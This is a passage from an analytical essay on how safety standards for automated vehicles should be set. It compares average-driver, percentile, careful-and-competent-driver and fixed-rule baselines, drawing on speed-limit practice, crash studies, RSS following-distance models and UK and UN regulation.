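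The safety specialist Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that the public will judge these vehicles by an average. He expects people to ask after each serious crash whether they themselves would have avoided it, and a company can't answer that question with a good crash rate. In his main example, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over and stopped, then started moving again and dragged the person along the street. Koopman thinks an inattentive human might have done about as badly up to the impact, but that no reasonable driver would have forgotten the person under the car.

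### The cost of waiting

The strongest argument against requiring self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver is that people die while such cars are being developed. Rafe and Das cite an estimate that about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If cars 10 per cent safer than the average driver had driven every mile, and deaths had fallen in proportion, about 3,700 of those people would have lived.

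RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that applies this reasoning over decades. In one scenario, cars 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run, though in some the totals were similar, according to the abstract of RAND's full report.

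The result depends partly on assuming that cars improve by driving on public roads. If developers can improve them mostly in simulation or with small test fleets, waiting does less harm. The early cars also need passengers, and few people in the survey by Shariff and colleagues would have ridden in one.

A car that is safer than the average driver reduces harm immediately only if the people who switch to it are about as dangerous as everyone else, or more so. On Goodall's figures, a car 10 per cent safer than average would have about 18 crashes per million miles. Replacing a drunk driver with it would prevent a lot of harm, but replacing a model driver, who has 13.5, would increase crashes by about a third. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* similarly describes such a car as a good choice for average and below-average drivers, but a bad one for people who drive much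 better than average.

Kalra herself thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. She warns that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. If a government would otherwise use them, the lives they save shouldn't be counted as lost by delaying automated cars.

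The argument has also changed since 2017, because at least one fleet is now much safer than the average driver. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. A regulator who required only average safety would hold Waymo's competitors to a lower standard than Waymo already meets. The argument from delay still favours admitting a car that is 10 per cent safer than the average driver if its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, but there will be more crashes if they would otherwise have taken a Waymo.

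## The case for a percentile of human behaviour

Half of all drivers break a limit set at the median, which makes it awkward to enforce or defend. A limit set at a higher percentile allows what most people do and excludes only the extreme, on the theory that ordinary behaviour is acceptable and that most of the danger comes from the few people far outside it. Huang, Zhang and Peng proposed such a limit for robot cars, whose lane changes could be no more aggressive than the 90th percentile of human lane changes. Researchers have suggested similar limits for AI agents, based on the range of actions people take.

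Road authorities have the longest experience with percentile limits, though they apply them to people. Under the 85th-percentile rule, an American traffic engineer measures how fast drivers go on a stretch of road and sets the limit at the speed that 85 per cent of them do not exceed, rounded to the nearest 5 mph. *Today's speed limits grew out of studies on rural roads* (McMurray, 2025) traces the rule to research from the 1930s and 1940s.

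### How a speed study works

State legislatures set default speed limits for whole classes of road. To post a different limit on a particular stretch, an engineer must do a study. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), written for the federal government, explains the procedure.

The engineer counts only free-flowing vehicles, whose drivers choose their speed without regard to the car in front. A vehicle commonly qualifies if it is more than five seconds behind the one ahead. The site has to be well away from traffic signals and junctions. The engineer can use a radar gun, a laser gun or rubber tubes laid across the road. People holding a radar gun tend to aim at cars that stand out, so they may follow a fixed rule, such as measuring every fifth car. They should not sit in anything that looks like a police car.

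Massachusetts and Ohio ask for the speeds of 100 vehicles in each direction, and Texas asks for 125. On a quiet road in Ohio, the engineer can stop after an hour even with fewer than 100. When 100 speeds are sorted from slowest to fastest, the 85th is the 85th-percentile speed.

If speeds on the road follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6 mph, a sample of 100 will usually give a result within 2 mph of the true value. Rounding to the nearest 5 mph can magnify a small error. For example, a result of 52 mph gives a limit of 50 mph, while 53 mph gives 55 mph.

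Counting only free-flowing cars avoids a problem with the headway recordings, where some gaps were short only because another driver had cut in. But the sample includes only people driving past, not those who live beside the road or walk along it.

### Why engineers trusted the 85th percentile

Supporters of the rule trust most drivers to judge what speed is safe. According to McMurray, the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) once said that drivers who want a higher limit could "vote with their feet" by pressing the accelerator.

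Another argument for a percentile is fairness. Speeds cluster in the middle of the distribution, so lowering the limit slightly there turns many drivers into offenders. TxDOT, the Texas highway department, gives an example in *Determining the 85th Percentile Speed* in which a limit 7 mph below the 85th percentile would unfairly penalise 25 per cent of drivers. Above the 85th percentile, there are fewer drivers and their speeds are more spread out, and the police can concentrate on them. Texas applies the same reasoning to slow drivers, so any minimum speed it posts should be within 5 mph of the 15th percentile.

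Other supporters argue that traffic is safest when everyone drives at a similar speed. Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, told McMurray that the rule is usually the safest way to narrow the speed gap between drivers who obey the limit and those who far exceed it. According to guidance from the State of Maine, limits set this way fall in the range where accident risk is lowest.

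Trusting drivers' judgement has the weakness that Learned Hand saw in common practice, since most people can be wrong together. NCHRP's *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, a review for highway agencies, notes that a disadvantage of the rule is that drivers may be poor judges of the harm they cause others. This objection doesn't refute the argument for uniform speeds, because differences in speed could cause crashes even if every driver chose badly. But that argument needs evidence, and the classic evidence is a 1964 study.

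### Solomon's crash data

*Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964) compared drivers who crashed with other drivers on 600 miles of main rural road in 11 states. Concealed instruments recorded the speeds of 290,000 drivers at 35 sites. For the nearly 10,000 drivers who crashed, Solomon took the speed before the emergency from accident reports. He divided the number who crashed at each speed by the miles that all drivers covered at that speed. At about 50 mph in the daytime, 911 drivers crashed in 715 million miles, a rate of 127 per 100 million miles.

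| Daytime speed (mph) | Share of all miles, % | Drivers in crashes per 100 million miles | People injured per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or less | 0.1 | 43,238 | 10,161 |
| 23–32 | 1.0 | 1,147 | 329 |
| 33–37 | 2.3 | 550 | 140 |
| 38–42 | 9.0 | 223 | 59 |
| 43–47 | 14.2 | 177 | 59 |
| 48–52 | 25.7 | 127 | 56 |
| 53–57 | 18.5 | 136 | 63 |
| 58–62 | 16.7 | 95 | 53 |
| 63–72 | 11.1 | 84 | 58 |
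| 73 or more | 1.4 | 139 | 175 |

The average speed was 52 mph, and the 85th percentile, interpolated from the table, was about 62 mph. Crash rates were lowest between 58 and 72 mph, a range that includes the 85th percentile. When Solomon grouped the roads by average speed, the safest speed was usually 5 or 10 mph above the average. Engineers already used the 85th-percentile rule by then, and these figures seemed to confirm it.

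The very high crash rates for slow vehicles are less reliable than they look. Vehicles doing 22 mph or less covered 0.1 per cent of the miles but accounted for a fifth of the daytime crash involvements. Few people drive along a main road at a steady 20 mph, so many of these drivers were probably turning, pulling out or slowing down. Solomon accepted that up to half of the involvements between 10 and 30 mph might have happened at junctions, but said that removing them would not change the basic pattern. Arithmetically he is right, since halving the rate of 1,147 still leaves it more than four times the rate at 50 mph.

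Solomon's measurements of ordinary traffic were also flawed. State engineers had chosen sites where nothing slowed cars below the road's usual speed, but the crashes could happen anywhere along the road. He therefore missed many of the slow cars that did not crash, while counting those that did.

The speeds of the drivers who crashed were also estimates, made by police officers or by the drivers themselves, who had a reason to give a low figure. About a fifth of the reports gave no speed. Solomon calculated that if every driver had understated their speed by 10 mph, the curve would approach a U shape, and fast driving would look much more dangerous than it does in the table.

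A crash rate also doesn't measure how bad the crashes are. For every 100 vehicles in crashes, 31 people were injured at 40 mph and 70 at 65 mph. The injury rate per mile was almost the same from 38 to 72 mph, so by that measure the driver at the 85th percentile was about as safe as the driver at the median.

Solomon found stronger evidence in rear-end collisions that speed differences are dangerous. In about a third of them, the two cars' speeds had differed by at least 30 mph, compared with about 1 per cent of pairs in normal traffic. Many of the German motorway crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied similarly involved one car approaching another that was slow or stationary. But a driver waiting in a queue has not chosen an unusual cruising speed, and the car would still have been there under a better speed limit.

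This is reasonable evidence that a car much slower or faster than the traffic around it is in more danger, but weak evidence for the 85th percentile in particular. All of it comes from rural roads in the 1950s, almost none of them built like motorways.

The US National Transportation Safety Board took a similar view in *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017). Murphy's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule* quotes the board's finding that there is "not strong evidence" that the 85th-percentile speed has the lowest crash rate on all types of road. It may have the lowest rate on some types, but the board still asked the federal government to delete its advice that limits should be within 5 mph of the 85th percentile.

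### How a limit can raise the next measurement

If a higher limit makes people drive faster, the 85th percentile will be higher in the next study, which will justify another increase. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, on the assumption that each 5 mph rise in the limit adds 3 mph to the 85th percentile.

| Study | Posted limit (mph) | Measured 85th percentile (mph) | New limit (mph) |
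|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 47 | 45 |
| Second | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Third | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| Fourth | 55 | 56 | 55 |

The limit rises by 15 mph, although the first study found drivers only 7 mph above it. The limit stops rising because drivers speed up by only 60 per cent of each increase. Without rounding, the total rise would be the initial 7 mph gap divided by 0.4, the fraction of each increase that drivers don't take up, or 17.5 mph. The limit would stop at 45 mph if drivers ignored the signs, and would keep rising indefinitely if they always drove 7 mph over the posted limit.

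The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much drivers respond to signs, and the evidence is mixed. In 2017 Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph. NCHRP's review describes a study by Hu and Cicchino, who measured speeds at 50 sites there and at 50 in Providence, where the limit had not changed. Average speeds fell by only 0.3 per cent, and the 85th percentile hardly moved. The odds of a car exceeding 35 mph fell by 29 per cent, however, so the new limit mostly affected the fastest drivers. But McMurray reports a 2019 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which each 5-mph rise in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5 per cent higher chance of deaths on interstate highways, which suggests that at least some drivers sped up.

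So the loop is probably real on some roads, but it should stop well before the worst case. Beeber replies that drivers follow the design of the road and that the number on the sign makes little difference. If he is right, there is no loop, but then posting the 85th percentile can't make speeds more uniform either, and that was the main safety argument for the rule.

A percentile that works as a maximum for people can also be a poor target for a fleet of identical machines. When a road authority posts the 85th-percentile speed as the limit, most people still drive more slowly. An automated car whose developer treats the limit as its cruising speed would drive faster than about 85 per cent of human drivers. If such cars made up 40 per cent of the traffic, and people drove as before, the median speed of all traffic would rise to a speed that only one human driver in six exceeds.

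### What the American manual now advises

The current edition of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) manual on road signs and signals, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), narrows the 85th-percentile rule without dropping it. The manual requires an engineering study that considers the road's context, but it mentions the percentile only in its guidance, which is recommended, not required.

The safety board got only part of what it asked for. On main roads in towns and suburbs, and on rural highways that serve as a main street, engineers should not base a limit on the 85th percentile until they have weighed other factors, including land use, walking and cycling, at least a year of crash records, and the median speed. On freeways, expressways and other rural highways, the posted limit should still be within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, provided the engineer has considered the other factors and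 found no reason to depart from it.

To address the feedback loop, the manual also advises engineers to consider whether changes to the road's layout or more enforcement would bring speeds down when past studies show that the 85th percentile has kept rising. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), which took effect in March, made technical corrections to the manual that the agency expects to have no substantive impact.

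A case in Ohio helps explain why officials wanted the change. Mitchaw Road, which has a 55-mph limit, passes two schools, a church, a busy park and a home for older people. McMurray reports that the local township wanted 40 mph or less and asked the county's engineers to study it. The engineers found that the 85th-percentile rule would put the limit at 60 mph. The limit stayed at 55 only because state law sets a maximum for that type of road.

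Ohio now lets cities use the 50th percentile instead where there are many pedestrians and cyclists. Officials could not have derived that choice from a speed study. They decided that people on foot should count for more on those streets, then picked a percentile that gave a lower speed. *Setting speed limits*, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), now advises reviewing the road when observed speeds exceed the intended speed, rather than automatically raising the limit.

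### A following distance based on human reactions

A percentile of gaps is harder to use than a percentile of speeds, because the gap a car needs depends on how fast both cars are going. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, calculates the minimum gap from the two speeds and four assumptions about how drivers react, accelerate and brake. Human behaviour can enter the limit through those four values. Elli, in *AV Safety Metrics*, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

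d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

- d is the minimum gap, in metres.
- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car, in metres per second.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time of the rear car, in seconds.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- c is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

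The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after u²/(2c) metres. The rear car does not respond for ρ seconds and may be speeding up during that time, which accounts for the first two terms. It then brakes at rate b and stops after another (v + aρ)²/(2b) metres. The minimum gap is just enough for the rear car to stop without hitting the front one, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

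Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, fitted the four assumed values to recorded driving. By Elli's account, they used three hours of recordings from two places on Los Angeles freeways, covering more than 30,000 vehicles. They selected cases of one car following another and called a case safety-critical if it involved braking of 4 metres per second squared or more, which was true of only 0.15 per cent of them.

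The researchers then used a computer to search for the values of ρ, a, b and c that minimised the total absolute difference between the formula's gaps and the gaps drivers kept, summed over all vehicles and moments. They fitted safe and safety-critical cases separately and used each group to check the other. The minimum gap fitted to safe driving had to be at least as long as the gaps in critical cases, so that those gaps would count as too short. The minimum gap fitted to critical cases could not be longer than the gaps in safe driving.

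Despite the name "minimum", this method tends to produce a gap near the middle of the human data rather than a low percentile, because the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. About half of ordinary following would then count as too close. A regulator who wanted a limit that only one driver in ten breaks could fit the formula by counting each metre by which it exceeds a real gap nine times as heavily as each metre by which it falls short.

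The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. Elli also tried 0.5 seconds, an assumed figure for an automated car. At 30 metres per second, that 1.42-second difference changes the first term alone by about 43 metres. The table gives the whole calculation for two cars at that speed, with invented values for the other assumptions (a = 1, b = 6 and c = 8 metres per second squared).

| Part of the formula | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.92 s |
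|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response at the original speed | 15.0 m | 57.6 m |
| Extra distance from speeding up | 0.1 m | 1.8 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 77.5 m | 84.9 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.2 m | 56.2 m |
| Minimum gap | 36.4 m | 88.1 m |

The minimum headway is 2.9 seconds when calculated with the human response time, which is close to what driving manuals advise. It falls to 1.2 seconds with the machine's response time, a little less than the median driver keeps on American highways. A developer could reasonably defend the longer gap because a person in the machine's place would need it, or the shorter one because it is all the machine needs if it does respond in half a second.

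The 1.92-second response time is a fitted value, not a measurement of how quickly people in Los Angeles react. Together with the other three values, it best reproduced the gaps those drivers left. The four values can partly compensate for one another, because a longer response time with stronger braking by the rear car gives much the same distance at a given speed. Replacing only the response time, as in the 0.5-second comparison, is therefore a rough guide to how closely a faster-reacting machine could safely follow.

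### Allowing for other people's extremes

The tail of human behaviour matters differently for c, the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. Because c describes what other drivers might do to the automated car, leaving out extreme cases makes the limit less safe.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for an automated car must include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how fast it may be going. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The standard leaves developers and regulators to choose the numbers for the place where the car will drive.

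Those numbers can matter as much as the response time. With the same invented values and a half-second response, the minimum gap at 30 metres per second is 18 metres if the front car is expected to brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, 36 metres if that maximum is 8, and 48 metres if it is 10.

Raising the percentile therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. Moving a speed limit from the 85th to the 95th percentile of human speeds lets the automated car drive faster, while moving the assumed braking of other drivers from the 95th to the 99th percentile makes it keep further back.

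Leaving out even a very small tail can be disastrous here. In the Los Angeles recordings, braking stayed below 4 metres per second squared in 99.85 per cent of cases. Suppose a developer treated anything harder as too rare to matter and set c to 4. In the example above, the formula would then assume that the front car needs 112 metres to stop. That is more than the rear car needs in total, so the formula would require no gap. The gap is meant to protect against hard braking in an emergency, which these assumptions would exclude.

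Allowing for everything physically possible would not work either. A car that had to be ready for any pedestrian on the pavement to jump in front of it could hardly drive down a city street. The word "reasonably" lets a developer exclude such cases, but someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be, given the harm it could cause, before the car may ignore it.

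## The case for the careful and competent driver

A percentile limit depends on what drivers do, so it becomes looser if they all drive worse. Supporters of an ideal baseline avoid this by judging machines against how people ought to drive. Britain takes its ideal, the "careful and competent" driver, from criminal law. Under that law, motorists drive carelessly if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if they fall far below it and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver.

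Most people probably fall below this standard now and then, but few would defend doing so. Supporters see no reason to make allowances for drunk or distracted driving in a machine, since it can't drink or look at a phone.

### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the law on automated vehicles over four years. They asked the public to choose between three safety standards and reported the 89 responses in their joint report of January 2022.

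| An automated vehicle should be | Responses |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer, overall, than the average human driver | 24 |
| Something else, including modified versions of these | 38 |

The commissions saw a large difference between the first standard and the third, because competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents.

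Some respondents wanted to make the first standard more precise. Cycling UK, a charity, suggested that the vehicle should never do anything for which a learner would lose points in a driving test. Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, proposed a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance available. That baseline would combine human and machine performance, and it would rise as the assistance improved.

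The commissions worried mainly that an average standard would conflict with how society treats bad driving. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If automated vehicles only had to match the average driver, a regulator would have to tolerate an occasional crash of the kind a drunk driver causes, with no driver to punish. This explains well why people might reject a machine that reduces deaths overall. It doesn't show that a stricter standard would save more lives, and such a standard might save fewer because it would delay the vehicles' introduction.

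The commissions regarded the choice as political and left it to ministers. They recommended only that the Transport Secretary publish a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. The country used for comparison matters because the commissions put road deaths in some American states and EU countries at over four times the British level.

### From consultation to statute

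The government of the day then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Several wanted something more ambitious, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the standard or that collisions would fall, so the 39 per cent probably didn't agree on an alternative. Many people also asked what a careful and competent driver was.

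The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the Transport Secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

Requiring automated vehicles to drive as safely as careful and competent motorists doesn't guarantee that travel will become safer overall. Buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, as the commissions pointed out. If automated taxis met the standard but took most of their passengers from buses, they could still make travel more dangerous.

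The department published a draft of the statement, containing ten principles, on 17 June 2026. Under these principles, self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, deal with hazards early, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. They should also improve safety for everyone, take particular care around vulnerable people, respond properly to the emergency services, drive themselves only in the conditions their designers intended, and suit the territory where they operate.

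The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (law firm CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it should receive the final statement in 2027, so the principles could still change (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

None of the ten includes a number, but the Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads and at least double that in the wet. Even the older drivers in Beale and Ali's American data left less than two seconds for nearly half of their miles. The British ideal for following distance is therefore stricter than the median of most groups of drivers, and its figure comes from written advice rather than from measurements of careful drivers.

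### The government's reasons

The Department for Transport argues that a careful and competent driver is better than average because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, as well as capable drivers who don't always take care. It also cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that automated vehicles can already outperform the average driver.

It gives three reasons for not setting a higher standard. First, nobody has defined one, and when the department asked what one would look like, many of the behaviours people listed were the same ones they had listed for careful and competent driving. Second, the draft UN rules also use the careful and competent driver, so a stricter British standard would place extra demands on manufacturers. Third, those demands would probably delay the vehicles and any safety benefits they bring.

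The lack of a definition is the weakest of these, because it is easy to describe something better than a careful human. Suppose a sensor on a car's roof detects a child behind a parked van, where a human driver could not see them. If the child runs out and the car hits them, a careful human might have done the same, but many people would still expect the car to have slowed down because it had detected the child. A higher standard could require a vehicle to act on everything it detects. The draft principle on hazards may already imply this, since it calls for vehicles to predict and detect hazards and act in good time, but a manufacturer could reply that the overall standard is a human one.

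Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or safety similar to that of the best few per cent. The department decided against this mainly because the evidence would arrive too late. It has to authorise a vehicle before the vehicle has driven far in Britain, and British trials are small.

Goodall's American crash rates imply that an average driver would have about 2.0 crashes over 100,000 miles and a sober, attentive and cautious driver about 1.4. Nobody could tell from a 100,000-mile trial which of the two a vehicle resembled. Deaths are so much rarer than crashes that the commissions expected a comparison of deaths to take billions of miles.

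The department also had doubts about the benchmark itself. Crash rates differ between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble collecting the data.

It therefore defined the standard by behaviours, which an examiner can test in advance. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. Officials will first use the adapted framework to assess commercial pilot schemes.

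The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Whether this holds depends on which behaviours the examiners test. Autoware followed other cars well, and its testers discovered how often it hit pedestrians only because they staged emergencies.

### How good is a careful and competent driver?

"Better than average" covers every driver from just above the middle to the best in the country. The most specific description in the British draft is in the tenth principle, under which any data a developer uses to compare a vehicle with human drivers should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

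The careful and competent driver is close to Goodall's "model" driver, who had about a third fewer crashes than average. If British drivers are similar, the principle describes someone clearly better than average but not exceptional.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a narrower definition of the careful and competent driver for its assessments of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. The Department for Transport reports that, under this definition, the driver is as proficient as someone who qualifies to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. This usefully identifies real people whose driving researchers could record. But they qualify by how they drive under observation, which doesn't show how often they crash.

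The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) puts the standard higher still. Two consultancies, DG Cities and Reed Mobility, prepared it after six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a Norfolk village. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. In surveys, the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 45 to 17 per cent.

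The participants had started with different ideas of what the phrase meant. Most of the drivers believed most British motorists were already careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. In Stirling, some non-drivers equated the standard with the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers met it. Others complained that it left out experience, since a 17-year-old who has just passed the test might be both careful and competent.

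During the sessions, the facilitators showed a graph of driving quality that put the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Participants accepted the benchmark only when they understood this difference. The rise to 73 per cent therefore partly reflects support for the facilitators' definition, and the phrase would probably get less support without it.

Participants applied this high standard strictly. When shown accounts of road incidents, they rarely accepted an excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. They also wanted an independent body to check the vehicles, and many distrusted information from the manufacturers.

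The workshop report concludes that official criteria should equate the benchmark with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's consultation, published three months later, says only that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one.

The law on careless driving supports the looser wording. Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is an offence. If only the very best drivers reached that standard, almost everyone else would be breaking the law whenever they drove, and the courts do not treat motorists that way. The government could still hold machines to the standard of the very best drivers, but it would then be using the phrase in a new sense. Unless it does, the workshops have tested public support for a stricter standard than the one ministers have proposed.

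### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Department for Transport quotes the draft's central sentence, under which the safety of an automated driving system must, "as a general concept", be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* shortened this to a "competent human driver". That omits the requirement to be careful, which a skilled driver can fail to meet by reading a text message at the wheel.

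The new regulation cannot come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News also expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months.

The phrase "as a general concept" gives manufacturers wide discretion. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation depends less on strict pass marks than on a manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough).

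Under the draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is and how it applies the idea, allowing for national differences. The manufacturer may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, as UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping already does with mathematical models, or show that the vehicle behaves in certain ways, or do both. The guidance doesn't favour either approach.

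Two companies could therefore satisfy the same wording with different baseline drivers. One might model an attentive motorist who brakes at an ordinary rate, and another might use recordings of professional chauffeurs. Approval authorities can reject a poor explanation, but the company being judged still chooses the baseline first. People in the British workshops objected to this sort of arrangement as companies "marking their own homework".

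### Drivership

People who try to define a good driver usually list virtues. The workshop participants wanted drivers to be calm, patient, observant and considerate, among other things. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, found similar lists in academic work, where researchers variously describe good drivers as courteous, assertive, smooth, empathetic and fuel-efficient. They think such lists are a poor basis for a standard, because researchers disagree about which traits matter and which trait is best depends on the situation.

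Four of the seven authors work at Waymo. Their alternative, Drivership, starts from what road users expect of one another. They separate what people expect drivers to do, what people think drivers ought to do, and what drivers could do to improve the road system.

Their example is a minor collision on an American freeway. From experience, one might expect the other driver to flee. Most people think both drivers should pull over onto the shoulder. It might be safer still for both to take the next exit and stop there, which would reduce the risk of a second crash.

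On this account, good driving is what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate this with stopping distances from 60 mph. The average car needed 132 feet in 2021 and a recent record was 86 feet, so nobody can reasonably demand 75. Stopping within 125 feet is feasible, while 175 feet is not good enough.

The distinction is useful because an automated car needs both a prediction of how other people will drive and a standard for its own driving. It should assume that some of the drivers around it are drunk, but it should not drive like them. Raising the percentile of human behaviour that the car expects from others makes it more cautious, while raising the percentile that sets its own limits allows it to take more risks.

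It is less clear how to establish what drivers ought to do. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues name many possible sources, including traffic law, training materials and interviews, and say that no single one is enough. They also restrict Drivership to norms that most people in the relevant population follow, so the standard again depends on what typical drivers do. One of their examples of what people ought to do is drive at a safe speed, anchored by the posted limit, yet the typical teenager in Beale and Ali's data drove above the limit on 65-mph roads. If most drivers speed, either obeying the limit isn't part of Drivership there or the restriction is too strong. The British draft avoids this problem by requiring vehicles to obey speed limits.

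Waymo also stands to benefit from the idea. Under Drivership, the risk from a car's behaviour can count as reasonable even if a severe crash follows, provided the car drove properly. Courts treat human drivers in much the same way, and it would be unfair to blame a car for every crash it is involved in. But the Drivership standard depends heavily on who decides what "properly" means.

### Whether the standard is too vague

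Even supporters of the "careful and competent driver" standard complain that nobody can measure it. A driver at the Stirling workshop counted "15 different opinions about what it means" and found that unsettling. The International Underwriting Association, which supported the standard in the Law Commissions' consultation, wanted it expressed in numbers, perhaps as the rate and severity of incidents.

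Defenders of the standard usually reply that British courts have applied it for decades without a numerical threshold. The courts hear what the driver did and what the road was like, then decide whether a competent and careful person would have driven that way. Even a critic of the standard, the transport technology association ITS United Kingdom, told the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart that the details would probably end up in court anyway.

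This shows that people can use the standard to judge an incident after it happens. Authorising a vehicle is harder, because the authority must decide in advance how it should handle situations that nobody has listed. A court would easily condemn what the Cruise robotaxi did to the pedestrian underneath it, but a tester might never have thought to check for it.

A driving examiner is a closer comparison than a court, because examiners also decide in advance and without a crash rate, after watching one short drive. They can do this because people are alike in many ways that the test doesn't cover. Someone who can handle a roundabout will almost certainly recognise a person lying in the road. Nobody can assume that about software, so a behavioural test for machines has to cover far more situations than one for people, and regulators have to keep monitoring the vehicles after they pass.

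The British scheme includes such monitoring. Each year the Transport Secretary must report on how well the authorised vehicles have performed, including whether they have been at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To answer that from crash records, officials will need a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. The draft principles don't give one, and the national statistics cover all drivers.

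## The case for fixed rules instead of a human baseline

Officials who have no crash rate for careful drivers could stop comparing machines with people. On this view, a machine's limits should come from traffic law, which applies however many drivers break it, or from a level of risk set independently of human crash rates.

Regulators already judge risk in ways that need not involve human drivers. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the usual test in the United States and the European Union is whether a product is free of unreasonable risk. In Britain, the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that a company must take every precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to its benefit.

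A fixed limit stays the same when human driving gets worse or the car is used in another country. Koopman and Widen put road deaths at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car that only had to match local drivers could therefore kill 2.6 times as many people per mile in the United States as in the United Kingdom. A limit of, say, one death per 200 million miles would be the same in both. But someone has to choose that number, and it is hard to explain how strict it is without comparing it with human driving.

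A limit based on a human baseline is also hard to check. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Over 270 million miles, a fleet exactly at a hypothetical limit of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles would have 1.35 deaths on average, so it could easily have none or three. A police officer can see in seconds whether a car followed a fixed rule, such as stopping at a stop sign.

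### Offences by design

The argument for holding machines to the law, even where most people break it, goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary driving includes many offences, such as the widespread speeding in Beale and Ali's data.
2. A person who rolls through a stop sign makes a choice or a slip at one junction. If a machine does it, the developer either programmed it to or failed to prevent it, and every car with the same software will tend to do it again.
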